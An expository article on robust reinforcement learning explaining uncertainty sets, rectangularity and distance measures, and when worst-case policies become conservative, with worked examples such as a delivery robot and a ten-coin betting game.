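# When robust reinforcement-learning policies become conservative: uncertainty sets and the decision threshold

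## What is a robust policy, and what does it mean to call it conservative?

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward. The aim is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time. Many methods compute the policy from a model of how actions change the state. That model is usually an estimate, and a policy that does very well under the estimate can do badly in a system that behaves a little differently. Robust reinforcement learning therefore replaces the single model with a set of plausible models and looks for the policy whose worst result over the set is as good as possible. Such policies have a reputation for being too conservative, but researchers use "conservative" for two different things, and whether that reputation is accurate depends partly on which one they mean.

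### Markov decision processes

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). In a small example, a delivery robot makes one trip a day from a depot. It can take a detour, which earns a reward of 4 and always brings it home, or a shortcut across ice, which earns 10 but wrecks the robot with probability 0.1. A wrecked robot stays wrecked and earns nothing more.

The example has two states (at the depot, wrecked) and, at the depot, two actions (detour, shortcut). The transition model $P(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The reward function $r(s,a)$ gives the rewards of 4 and 10. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, here 0.9, makes each day's reward count for less than the previous day's. Grand-Clément (2026) points out in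 the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that $1-\gamma$ can also be read as the chance that the process stops after any given step. For the robot, that would be a one-in-ten chance each day that the delivery contract ends.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. Its return is the expected discounted sum of rewards,

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

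and the value $V(s)$ of a state is the return from that state onward. If the robot always takes the detour, the depot is worth $4+0.9\times 4+0.9^2\times 4+\dots = 4/(1-0.9)=40$. If it always takes the shortcut, the value solves $V = 10 + 0.9\times 0.9\times V$, because the robot comes home with probability 0.9 and a wreck is worth nothing. That gives $V = 10/0.19$, or about 52.6. For a general wreck probability $q$ the shortcut is worth $10/(0.1+0.9q)$.

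One does not have to compare whole policies in this way. The Bellman equation finds the best one state by state:

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

At the depot, with $V=52.6$, the shortcut scores $10+0.81\times 52.6=52.6$ and the detour $4+0.9\times 52.6=51.4$, so the shortcut is better. For finitely many states and actions, the equation has exactly one solution, and a policy that takes a maximising action in every state is optimal wherever the process starts, without needing memory or randomness. A computer can find the solution by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Each pass shrinks the largest error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. From a guess of zero, the depot's value goes to 10, then 18.1, then 24.7.

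### From one model to a set of models

So far we have treated the wreck probability of 0.1 as known. Suppose it is instead an estimate from 50 recorded crossings by similar robots, where five crossings ended in a wreck. The true rate could easily be 0.07 or 0.15. The best-guess model is called the nominal model, written $\hat P$. The ordinary approach is to compute the best policy for $\hat P$ and hope that it also does well in models close to $\hat P$.

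The robust approach collects the plausible models in an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, which some papers call an ambiguity set, and solves a maximin problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} R(\pi,P).$$

The inner minimum is the robust value of the policy, and the model that attains it is the policy's adversarial model. Researchers often describe the problem as a game in which the agent first commits to a policy and an imaginary opponent, sometimes called Nature, then picks the model that gives that policy the lowest value. This worst-case choice guarantees that the policy earns at least its robust value if the true model lies in the set. The guarantee carries over to sets built from data. Grand-Clément notes in an exercise that if a procedure produces sets that contain the true model with probability 95 per cent, the robust policy earns at least its computed robust value with at least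 that probability.

For an arbitrary uncertainty set, the maximin problem is much harder than the ordinary one. Grand-Clément gives an example with only two possible models. In one, the first action leads to a rewarding state and the second to a worthless state, and in the other the outcomes are swapped. A policy without memory can guarantee only half of the attainable reward, by tossing a coin every time. A policy with memory needs to toss the coin only once, because the resulting state shows which action to take from then on. So the best robust policy may need to remember the past, which an ordinary MDP never requires. Even computing the robust value of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which roughly means that no efficient general method is likely to exist.

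### Rectangular sets and the robust Bellman equation

Most work avoids these difficulties by assuming that the set is rectangular. In a set that is rectangular in state and action, each pair $(s,a)$ has its own set $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ of possible next-state distributions, and every combination of choices from these sets is an allowed model. The robust version of the Bellman equation is then

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

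The best action maximises the immediate reward plus the discounted worst-case expected value of the next state. If the reward also depends on the next state, the reward term moves inside the minimum. The only extra computation compared with an ordinary MDP is one minimisation for each action.

Rectangularity makes this recursion possible for the same reason that the ordinary Bellman equation works. An agent can choose its action in one state without limiting its choices in others, so maximising state by state finds the best policy. Minimising state by state finds the worst model only if the opponent has the same freedom. It lacks that freedom when a single unknown number $p$, say the chance of frost, governs the transitions out of two different states. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the worst case is $p=1$ for one state and $p=0$ for the other. A state-by-state minimum would combine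 these incompatible models into a worst case that cannot occur. In a rectangular set, the combined model is itself a member, so the calculation is exact. One can even treat the opponent's problem as an MDP in which the "actions" are the allowed transition distributions and the rewards have their signs reversed.

In a looser version, rectangular in state only, the opponent chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions within a state may be linked. The recursion still holds if the set is closed and convex, though the best policy may have to randomise. With rectangularity in state and action, a deterministic policy is enough. Grand-Clément proves that, among compact convex sets, only those rectangular in state guarantee, for every reward function and discount factor, a single robust policy that is optimal from every starting distribution, so loosening the assumption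 further gives up this guarantee. However, a rectangular set may contain unfavourable combinations that the designer never thought plausible, which affects how cautious the policy is over a long sequence of decisions.

Grand-Clément traces the framework to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave, who already used what is now called state-action rectangularity and noted the similarity to Shapley's 1953 stochastic games. The modern form comes from 2005 papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui. In 2013, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem named the state-only version "s-rectangular" and showed that general uncertainty sets may require policies with memory.

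### Measuring how far a model may stray

A common way to build $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ is to include every distribution $p$ with $D(p,\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a))\le\rho$, where $D$ measures how far $p$ is from the nominal distribution and $\rho$ is the radius. A designer may set a different radius for each state and action, for instance a smaller one where there are more data. The choice of $D$ matters as much as the radius. Three measures are common, and we can compare them using one change to the robot's shortcut. Suppose the nominal probabilities are 0.9 for reaching home and 0.1 for a wreck, and the new ones are 0.8 and 0.2.

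Total variation (TV) distance is the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,\hat p)=\tfrac12\sum_{s'}|p(s')-\hat p(s')|.$$

Here the distance is $\tfrac12(0.1+0.1)=0.1$. Many papers omit the factor of one half and use the sum of absolute differences (the $\ell_1$ distance), so their radii are twice as large for the same set.

TV takes no account of how far the probability travels. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ does. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, explain it as the work of reshaping one pile of sand into another, where the work depends on how much sand moves and how far. Let $\kappa(x,y)$ be the amount of probability that moves from outcome $x$ to outcome $y$, and $d(x,y)$ the distance between them. Then

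$$W_1(p,\hat p)=\min_{\kappa\ge 0}\sum_{x,y}\kappa(x,y)\,d(x,y),$$

where the amounts leaving each $x$ (counting any that stays in place) must add up to $\hat p(x)$ and the amounts arriving at each $y$ to $p(y)$. The designer has to supply $d$. If home and a wreck lie 5 units apart, moving 0.1 of probability between them costs $0.1\times 5=0.5$. Moving the same 0.1 from home to a third outcome only 1 unit away, such as coming back with a scratched panel, would cost 0.1, while the TV distance would be 0.1 in both cases.

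The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the distributions outcome by outcome, through the ratio of their probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)=\sum_{s'}p(s')\ln\frac{p(s')}{\hat p(s')}.$$

For the shortcut, the divergence is $0.2\ln 2+0.8\ln(0.8/0.9)\approx 0.044$. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.037, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It also depends on the support of the nominal distribution, which is the set of outcomes with positive probability. If $\hat p$ gives a wreck zero probability and $p$ gives it positive probability, the divergence is infinite. Zhu and colleagues give this as one reason for using transport distances, which stay finite and informative even when two distributions share no outcomes.

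The same change therefore measures 0.1 in TV, 0.5 in $W_1$ and 0.044 in KL, so readers can't judge how pessimistic a set is from its radius without knowing the measure.

### Two things called conservatism

Now suppose the detour is known exactly, while the shortcut's distribution may lie anywhere within a given TV radius of the nominal one. Since home has a higher value than a wreck, the adversarial model has the highest wreck probability the radius allows. Setting $q$ to that probability in $10/(0.1+0.9q)$ gives the shortcut's robust value.

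| TV radius | Highest wreck probability | Robust value of shortcut | Robust value of detour | Robust policy takes | Its return under the nominal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 52.6 | 40 | shortcut | 52.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 42.6 | 40 | shortcut | 52.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 35.7 | 40 | detour | 40 |

At a radius of 0.05, the robust value is 42.6, about 10 below the nominal value. This may seem pessimistic as a forecast, but the robot acts exactly as it would have anyway, so no deliveries are lost. As long as the uncertainty set contains the nominal model, the minimum return over the set cannot exceed the nominal return for any policy, and it is lower whenever the set contains a model that is worse for that policy. People reasonably call such a value conservative, but it is not evidence that the robot behaves conservatively.

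At a radius of 0.10, the robot switches from the shortcut to the detour because the uncertainty set now includes a model in which the shortcut earns less. If the nominal model is correct, this switch lowers expected return by 12.6, nearly a quarter. The policy is conservative in the sense that affects behavior, since it gives up return under the nominal model by taking a more cautious action. A conservative policy can still be the better choice. If the ice in fact wrecks one robot in five, the detour earns 40 and the shortcut 35.7.

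The literature uses both senses of "conservative", sometimes in the same experiment. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) compares a set that is rectangular in state with an r-rectangular set, which links the transitions of different states. It describes the linked set as giving a "less conservative estimate of the worst-case reward", which refers to a number rather than to behaviour. It also reports how the robust policies perform under the nominal model, on a scale where the nominal policy's return is 100. Across three settings, the policy from the linked set returned 100, 92.92 and 92.92, and the policy from the state-rectangular set returned 91.48, 91.35 and 89.56. Robustness therefore reduced nominal return by between zero and a little over 10 per cent, so it does not always involve a loss.

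Complaints about over-caution soon followed the papers of 2005. In *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2006), Xu and Mannor objected that worst-case analysis treats the nominal model as just another member of the uncertainty set, although it may well be close to the truth. They warned that the resulting policy can be mediocre under every model. They added that the set is often based on an ad hoc criterion, so the policy's merit depends on a choice that nobody has properly defended. Their objection concerns how the policy behaves, and they proposed optimising nominal and worst-case return together.

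A more recent criticism concerns the imaginary opponent. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone in uncertain wind. The wind does not depend on the drone's policy, so planning only for the wind that would hurt that policy most may be too cautious. The paper also shows that the maximin objective can fail to single out one policy. In its example, an agent tries to get from a state with reward 0 to a state with reward 1 per step. One action succeeds with probability $\xi$ and the other with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ may be anything from 0 to 0.5. At $\xi=0$ neither action succeeds, so every policy has a robust value of zero and is robust-optimal. Yet the second action is strictly better for any $\xi$ above zero. With the paper's discount factor of 0.9 and a nominal $\xi$ of 0.25, its equations give a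 return of 4.5 for the second action and 2.9 for the first. An algorithm that returned the first action would lose more than a third of the nominal return without gaining any worst-case protection.

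## Why can a robust policy play safe when the nominal model favours the risk?

The delivery robot switched from the shortcut to the detour somewhere between a TV radius of 0.05 and one of 0.10. The two routes are worth the same when $10/(0.1+0.9q)=40$, which gives a wreck probability $q$ of one in six. Only the larger uncertainty set includes a probability that high. The decision threshold is the boundary in the space of models where two actions are equally good, and a robust policy usually differs from the nominal one because its uncertainty set crosses that boundary.

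### A single decision

A decision with only one step shows this without any discounting. An agent can take a safe action that pays $c=0.10$ for certain, or a risky action that pays $+1$ with probability $p$ and $-1$ otherwise. On average the risk is worth $p-(1-p)=2p-1$. The two actions are equally good when

$$2p-1=c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{1+c}{2}=0.55.$$

*Q-Learning Under Finite Model Uncertainty* (Sester and Decker, 2026) uses this decision to test a learning algorithm. In its version, the agent moves from a starting state to a good state or a bad one and earns nothing afterwards, so the discount factor makes no difference. The uncertainty set is a list of two candidate models, with $p=0.60$ and $p=0.61$, rather than a ball around one nominal model. Both lie above the threshold, and the risk is worth 0.20 under the worse one, so the robust policy takes it. When 0.61 is replaced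 with 0.45, the robust value of the risk drops to $-0.10$ and the robust policy plays safe.

Now take $p=0.60$ as the nominal model and let the set reach down by different amounts.

| Lowest $p$ in the set | Robust value of the risk | Value of the safe action | Robust choice | Gain from playing safe if the lowest $p$ is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | risk | −0.10 |
| 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.10 | risk | −0.04 |
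| 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.10 | safe | 0.02 |
| 0.45 | −0.10 | 0.10 | safe | 0.20 |

Lowering the worst-case probability of success from 0.60 to 0.57 reduces the risky action's robust value by 0.06, nearly a third, but doesn't change the agent's behaviour. A further drop to 0.54 reduces the value by another 0.06 and makes the agent switch to the safe action. The critical radius for this decision is 0.05 in TV distance, where the uncertainty set reaches the threshold. If the nominal model is right, the switch halves the expected payoff, from 0.20 to 0.10.

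The upper end of the set does not affect which action the policy chooses. Sets from 0.54 to 0.60, from 0.54 to 0.66 and from 0.54 to 0.99 all lead to the same action. If a designer widens the set equally in both directions because the estimate could be wrong either way, only the change at the lower, unfavourable end can alter the policy's behaviour.

### Why some model must reverse the ranking

The same reasoning works for whole policies and for any uncertainty set. Let $\pi_N$ be the policy that is optimal under the nominal model, and let $\pi_R$ be a robust policy whose robust value is strictly higher. Let $P^-$ be the adversarial model of $\pi_N$, the one that gives it its lowest return. Then

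$$R(\pi_R,P^-)\;\ge\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi_R,P)\;>\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi_N,P)\;=\;R(\pi_N,P^-).$$

The first step holds because a policy's return under any model in the set is at least its minimum over the set. The second is the assumption, and the third is the definition of $P^-$. So the robust policy has a higher return than the nominal policy under $P^-$, but not under the nominal model. The set must therefore contain a model on the other side of the threshold from the nominal model.

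The threshold lies between the nominal model and $P^-$. As the mixture of the two shifts gradually from the nominal model to $P^-$, the difference between the two policies' returns changes sign. Grand-Clément proves that the return changes continuously with the transition probabilities, so the difference must be zero at some mixture. He also proves that $P^-$ exists whenever the set is compact, which covers any finite list of models. If no model attains the minimum, one that comes close enough can take the place of $P^-$. The argument doesn't use rectangularity or any particular distance measure.

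In the example with a set reaching 0.54, $P^-$ is the model with $p=0.54$, where the risky action earns 0.08 and the safe one 0.10. In a larger problem, a designer can use the result as a diagnostic by computing the nominal policy's adversarial model, running both policies in it, and checking whether the model is realistic. If it is absurd, for example because ice wrecks nine robots in ten, the robust policy may be cautious only because the set is badly drawn.

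The word "strictly" in the assumption excludes ties. When there is a tie, a solver can return the worse of two robust-optimal policies, as in the earlier example with success probabilities $\xi$ and $2\xi$. Abate and colleagues also tested this with PRISM, a widely used program for analysing MDPs, on a grid where the agent sometimes slips and stays in place. For each direction, the agent could choose between an action with a known slip probability and one whose slip probability lay in an interval with the known probability as its upper end. The second action is never worse and usually better, but both have the same worst case, so a policy that always prefers the known slip probability looks cautious but gains no worst-case protection. On a grid of 100 states, PRISM selected the better action in 90 per cent of states when it came first in the input file and in 22 per cent when it came last.

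### When the agent has to estimate the models

The result applies to the set the agent uses to compute its policy. If the agent has to estimate the candidate models, its estimated set may cross the threshold even though the true candidates do not. We can work out how often this happens in Sester and Decker's experiment, because they withheld both success probabilities from the agent and let it draw samples from each candidate.

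One of the methods compared was a robust planner that estimates the two success rates and acts on the lower one. With 20 samples from each candidate, its expected loss was 0.0624. Each wrong choice of the safe action gives a loss of 0.10, so the planner played safe about 62 per cent of the time, although the risk was the correct robust choice. It took the risk only if both candidates produced at least 12 successes in 20, because 11 in 20 is exactly 0.55 and ties went to the safe action. A planner that pooled the samples and ignored robustness played safe in about 29 per cent of simulated runs, so sampling noise explains part of the caution, and taking the lower of two noisy estimates adds a good deal more. With 1,000 samples per candidate, the robust planner played safe in fewer than one run in a thousand.

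Sester and Decker propose a robust form of Q-learning, which learns the value of each action directly from sampled rewards. It uses past samples to decide which candidate looks worse, then scores the action with a fresh sample from that candidate. This removes some of the downward bias, and with 20 samples the method played safe about 39 per cent of the time. But the bias is useful when caution is correct. In the version with a candidate at 0.45, the planner wrongly took the risk in about 8 per cent of runs, against 28 per cent for Q-learning. The experiment shows that a robust policy can be cautious because of how it was estimated, even if the designer chose a sensible set of models. It doesn't show that either method is better in general.

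### When a reversal is not enough

If the safe action has value $c$ under every model, the robust policy plays safe whenever at least one model in the set makes the risk worth less than $c$. The robust value of the risk is then also below $c$, while the robust value of the safe action is still $c$. In the example, the policy switches to the safe action exactly when the set contains a model with $p$ below 0.55.

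Safe actions often have bad cases of their own. Consider a set of three models with these values:

| Model | Risky action | Safe action | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.60 | 0.50 | risky |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.40 | safe |
| Third | 0.35 | 0.20 | risky |
| Lowest value | 0.30 | 0.20 | risky |

The second model reverses the nominal ranking, so the set crosses the threshold. But of the two actions, the robust choice is still the risky one, because its worst value is 0.30 and the safe action's worst value, under the third model, is 0.20. An action usually called safe may be exposed to a different danger from the one it avoids.

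A short calculation shows what has to happen for the policy to switch. Let $m$ be the amount by which the risk beats the safe action under the nominal model, and let $\ell_R$ and $\ell_S$ be the amounts by which each action's value falls from the nominal model to its own worst case. The safe action has the higher robust value when

$$\ell_R-\ell_S>m.$$

In the first example, with a set reaching 0.54, the risky action loses 0.12 and the safe action loses nothing. That loss exceeds the risky action's nominal advantage of 0.10, so the policy switches to the safe action. In the table, both actions lose 0.30, so the risky action keeps its advantage of 0.10 and the policy chooses it. The delivery robot's detour was worth 40 for certain. If the set also contained models in which flooding reduces the detour's value to 35, the robot would still take the icy shortcut even at a TV radius of 0.10, where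 the shortcut's robust value is 35.7.

This comparison covers only the two pure actions. If the set contains only the three models, the adversary has to take both actions' values from the same model, and an agent can exploit this by randomising. Taking the risk with probability 0.8 earns 0.32 under both the second and third models, slightly more than the 0.30 that always taking the risk guarantees. Under the nominal model it earns 0.58 instead of 0.60. The best robust policy is therefore a little cautious after all.

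Randomising has no benefit when the uncertainty set is rectangular in state and action. The adversary can then combine the risky action's 0.30 from the second model with the safe action's 0.20 from the third, so any weight on the safe action lowers the guarantee. A deterministic policy is therefore enough for such sets, as *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) also proves for its setting.

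### How probable is the adversarial model?

The maximin rule considers only whether a model belongs to the set, not how likely it is. Suppose the set consists of $p=0.60$ and $p=0.54$. The robust agent plays safe. An agent that gave each model a probability and maximised its average payoff would play safe only if it gave the 0.54 model a probability above five-sixths, since only then does the average success rate fall below 0.55. If a worse model replaces the 0.54 model, the required probability is lower: one third for $p=0.45$ and one twelfth for $p=0$. The maximin agent plays safe in all three cases, even if the designer thinks the bad model has only a one-in-a-million chance of being correct.

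Adding more favourable models to the set doesn't offset the least favourable one. Sester and Decker note that the minimum expected value over a list of candidates equals the minimum over all mixtures of them, so including every value between 0.54 and 0.60 leaves the robust policy unchanged.

The robust rule takes the worst case over models, but the agent still averages over outcomes within each model, so the rule is less extreme than "assume the worst" suggests. At $p=0.57$, the robust policy takes the risk even though the agent has a 43 per cent chance of losing 1. An agent that judged each action by its worst outcome would compare $-1$ with 0.10 and always play safe.

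The usual defence of maximin, a rule that ignores probability, applies to cases where nobody knows the odds. Cass Sunstein's essay *‘We simply do not know’* presents this defence for regulators, starting from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people can put probabilities on the outcomes, and uncertainty, where they cannot. The philosopher John Rawls held that maximin is reasonable when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond the guaranteed minimum, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the alternatives. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates this with a choice between an option that brings either \$100 or a bullet and one that brings either \$50 or a slap on the wrist. Without any idea of the odds, most people would presumably take the second. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be credible, so the designer still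 has to make a judgement about probability when deciding which models belong in the set.

Somebody who rejects maximin has to weight the models, and it is not obvious how. Even equal weights depend on how the designer happens to list the possibilities. If the candidate success rates are 0.60 and 0.45, their equally weighted average is 0.525, and the agent plays safe. Adding a third candidate at 0.61, almost a copy of the first, raises the average to 0.553, so the agent takes the risk. The near-copy does not change the maximin choice. Sunstein regards equal weighting as essentially arbitrary for a similar reason, since people who know nothing about the probabilities have no grounds for thinking them equal.

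The other part of the defence concerns losses that cannot be undone. An agent that loses 1 can often try again, so the average payoff over many attempts is a sensible guide, but a wrecked robot gets no further attempts. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen, 2020) develops this argument for an agent that maximises its worst-case expected reward over a set of world-models, with one parameter controlling the size of the set. Under an assumption about the models available to it, a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids causing "unprecedented events" with probability $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small chance of failure. The designers don't need to specify these events in advance. Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent may hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human or a policy known to be safe. Cohen shows that the agent's value comes to at least match the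 mentor's, while the probability of asking for help goes to zero. These guarantees are a considerable benefit for an agent that could do irreversible harm, but they apply to an idealised agent, not a practical algorithm.

Critics answer that maximin is far too cautious, and economists objected to Rawls that only people with infinite risk aversion would choose it, since most people would accept a slightly worse worst outcome for a large enough gain. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes the missing probabilities are known. He concedes that the objection could hold when the uncertainty is bounded, for example when a terrible outcome is known to have a probability between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent. Uncertainty sets in reinforcement learning are usually bounded in this way. In this example, a robust policy would give the terrible outcome a probability of 0.05 per cent rather than treat it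 as certain. The policy is still open to the objection that it gives no weight to the possibility that the true probability is lower.

That remaining objection is strongest when the designer has plenty of data. Suppose the nominal value of 0.60 comes from 60 successes in 100 trials. Those results are about twice as probable under $p=0.60$ as under $p=0.54$, so the lower value is quite plausible. With 600 successes in 1,000 trials, the ratio is about 1,500 to one. If the designer still leaves 0.54 in the set, the robust agent plays safe as before. This illustrates Xu and Mannor's complaint that worst-case analysis treats the nominal model as just another member of the set. The defence holds only if the deployed system may differ from the one that produced the data. For example, a thousand crossings in mild winters are a poor guide to the odds in a severe one.

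*Robust Successor Features* (2026) also raises the objection to the imaginary opponent from the drone example, and mentions alternatives that average over a subset of the models. The guarantee survives this objection because the robust value is a lower bound whichever model in the set is true, and someone can want a lower bound without believing in an opponent. The objection is a stronger criticism of the choice of action, since the bound matters much less to someone who wants good results in most of the plausible models than to someone who cannot tolerate a bad result.

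Sunstein argues that, even when no probabilities are available, the decision to use maximin should depend on how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and how much one gives up to avoid it. He imagines a technology that could bring \$2 billion a year in net benefits or cost \$10 million. Following maximin would mean banning it, although a loss of \$10 million may be tolerable. He also describes a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, alongside other serious hazards, some with a 90 per cent chance of occurring. If it spends whatever is necessary to remove the first catastrophe, it may have nothing left for the hazards that are very likely.

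The two questions separate cases in the safe-or-risky example that the maximin rule treats alike. With a set reaching 0.54, playing safe gains 0.02 if the adversarial model is true and gives up 0.10 if the nominal model is true. With a set reaching 0.45, it gains 0.20 and still gives up 0.10. The robust policy plays safe in both cases, although the gain under the adversarial model is ten times larger in the second.

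## How large must the uncertainty set be before the action changes?

The safe-or-risky decision had a critical radius of 0.05 in TV distance. In general, the critical radius is the smallest radius at which the robust policy's action in a given state differs from the nominal one. If the safe action has the same value under every model, the critical radius is the distance from the nominal model to the nearest point on the decision threshold,

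$$\rho_c=\min\{D(p,\hat p):\ \text{the two actions are equally good under } p\}.$$

If the safe action has bad cases of its own, this distance is only a lower bound on the critical radius.

When there are only two outcomes, the critical radius can be found with one subtraction. With more outcomes, the adversary can choose which probabilities to move and how far, so finding the radius requires solving a small optimisation problem.

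### A game with ten coins

*Robust Q-learning Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Uncertainty* (Neufeld and Sester, 2022) tests its method on a betting game. In each round, the agent sees how many of ten tossed coins show heads. It can bet that the next throw will have more heads, bet that it will have fewer, or sit out. If it bets, it wins \$1 when correct and loses \$1 otherwise, including on a tie.

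The nominal model is ten fair coins, so the next count follows the binomial distribution Bin(10, 0.5) regardless of the present count or the agent's action. From a count of 3, the next count is higher with probability 0.828, so an upward bet is worth $2\times 0.828-1=0.656$. From a count of 5, the next count is higher with probability only 0.377, and ties lose, so the agent does best to sit out. The game is symmetric, so a downward bet from 7 is worth the same as an upward bet from 3.

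The uncertainty sets are $W_1$ balls around Bin(10, 0.5), where the distance between two counts is their difference. Neufeld and Sester show that the distribution of heads for ten fair coins is $10\,|0.5-p|$ away from the distribution for ten coins with heads probability $p$. A ball of radius 0.5 therefore includes the distributions for every $p$ from 0.45 to 0.55, a ball of radius 1 those from 0.4 to 0.6, and a ball of radius 2 those from 0.3 to 0.7. The balls also contain many distributions that no set of ten identical coins could produce.

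With a discount factor of 0.45 and 50,000 training steps, ordinary Q-learning and its robust version learned these policies:

| Radius | Bets up from | Sits out at | Bets down from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nominal) | 0 to 4 | 5 | 6 to 10 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 2 | 3 to 7 | 8 to 10 |
| 1 | 0 and 1 | 2 to 8 | 9 and 10 |
| 2 | never | always | never |

The robust agents refuse some very good bets. At a radius of 0.5, the agent refuses a bet it would win 83 per cent of the time under the nominal model. At a radius of 1, it refuses one with a 95 per cent chance of winning, and at a radius of 2, it refuses to bet that ten tosses of a fair coin will include at least one head.

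Neufeld and Sester then played 100,000 rounds with each policy while varying the true probability of heads. The profits in dollars were:

| True probability of heads | Nominal policy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −31,386 | −24,728 | −8,174 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −18,438 | 4,554 | 15,201 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −1,567 | 16,491 | 11,091 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 22,892 | 13,323 | 4,387 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 35,082 | 9,920 | 2,050 | 0 |
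| 0.6 | 22,956 | 13,170 | 4,373 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −656 | 16,825 | 11,139 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −18,374 | 4,451 | 15,276 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −31,091 | −24,427 | −7,611 | 0 |

With fair coins, the robust policy for radius 0.5 earns 72 per cent less than the nominal policy, mostly because it bets in about 11 per cent of rounds instead of 75 per cent. When the probability of heads is 0.3, it does much better than the nominal policy. Counts then cluster around 3, where the nominal policy bets on a higher count although the chance of one is only 0.35. The robust policy does not bet at 3 or 4, but still makes the bets that remain profitable.

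Neufeld and Sester conclude that a larger radius is better when the misspecification is larger, which they attribute to larger balls covering more of the test coins. The table reasonably supports the conclusion, but it fits the explanation less well. The ball of radius 1 covers coins from 0.4 to 0.6, and at all three tested values in that range, the policy for radius 1 earns far less than the nominal policy. It beats the nominal policy only at 0.3 and 0.7, outside the ball. The policy for radius 2 does beat the nominal policy at the edges of its own ball, but only because the nominal policy loses \$1,567 at one edge and \$656 at the other. The biased coins in these balls therefore don't explain why the agents are so cautious, and we have to find the adversarial models to see what does.

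### Moving the nearest probability first

In a $W_1$ ball, the adversary has a transport budget equal to the radius. Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity*, write its problem as a linear program. With $\kappa(x',y)$ again the amount of probability moved from $x'$ to $y$, and $H(y)$ the reward plus all later value if the next count is $y$, the adversary solves

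$$\min_{\kappa\ge 0}\ \sum_{x',y}\kappa(x',y)\,H(y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_y \kappa(x',y)=\hat p(x'),\quad \sum_{x',y}\kappa(x',y)\,|x'-y|\le\rho.$$

Suppose for now that only the next payoff matters. An upward bet from count $x$ is worth $2P(X'>x)-1$, where $X'$ is the next count, and sitting out is worth 0, so the threshold is $P(X'>x)=\tfrac12$. Moving a given amount of probability from above $x$ to $x$ lowers the bet's value by the same amount wherever it starts, because it turns a win into a loss. The adversary therefore moves the probability nearest $x$ first, and only as far as $x$, since a tie counts as a loss.

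From a count of 4, the next count is higher with probability 0.623. The adversary has to move 0.123 of probability from 5 to 4, a distance of 1, which costs 0.123. From a count of 3, the winning probability is 0.828 and the adversary has to move 0.328. It takes all 0.205 of the probability at 4 and moves it one place, then takes the remaining 0.123 from 5 and moves it two places. The total cost is

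$$0.205\times 1+0.123\times 2=0.451.$$

For a count of 2, the adversary moves probability of 0.117 from 3, 0.205 from 4 and 0.123 from 5 to 2. Multiplying these amounts by their distances of 1, 2 and 3 and adding the results gives 0.896. The same calculation gives 1.386 for a count of 1 and 1.885 for a count of 0. The adversary takes 0.123 from 5 in all three cases because the counts from 6 upward hold 0.377 of the probability, and it leaves just enough at 5 to bring that up to one half.

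These five numbers reproduce all the published policies. A radius of 0.5 exceeds the first two, so the agent stops betting from 4 and 3. A radius of 1 also exceeds 0.896, and a radius of 2 exceeds all five. The agent refuses the downward bets from 6 to 10 at the same radii.

At a radius of 0.5 and a count of 3, the adversary moves all the probability on 4 heads, and 0.147 of the probability on 5, to exactly 3 heads. That outcome then has a probability of 47 per cent, and the probability of winning an upward bet falls to 0.476. Under the least favourable coin in the same ball, which has a heads probability of 0.45, the bet still wins 73 per cent of the time. Because the set is rectangular, the adversary can also choose a different distribution for each count, one against upward bets from 3 and another against downward bets from 7, whereas a single biased coin makes one of these bets worse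 and the other better. An agent that considered only a finite list of coins would therefore accept many of the bets that these agents refuse.

### What the future adds

So far the calculation has ignored later rounds. Including them can only raise the critical radius in this game. The nominal distribution is the same for every action, so betting and sitting out face the same ball of distributions. If $r$ is the payoff of the bet and $V$ the robust value of the next count, the robust value of betting satisfies

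$$\min_p\big(\mathbb E_p[r]+\gamma\,\mathbb E_p[V]\big)\ \ge\ \min_p \mathbb E_p[r]+\gamma\min_p\mathbb E_p[V].$$

The last term equals the robust value of sitting out. Betting is therefore better if its worst-case payoff is positive, so the critical radius is at least as large as the radius calculated from the next payoff alone.

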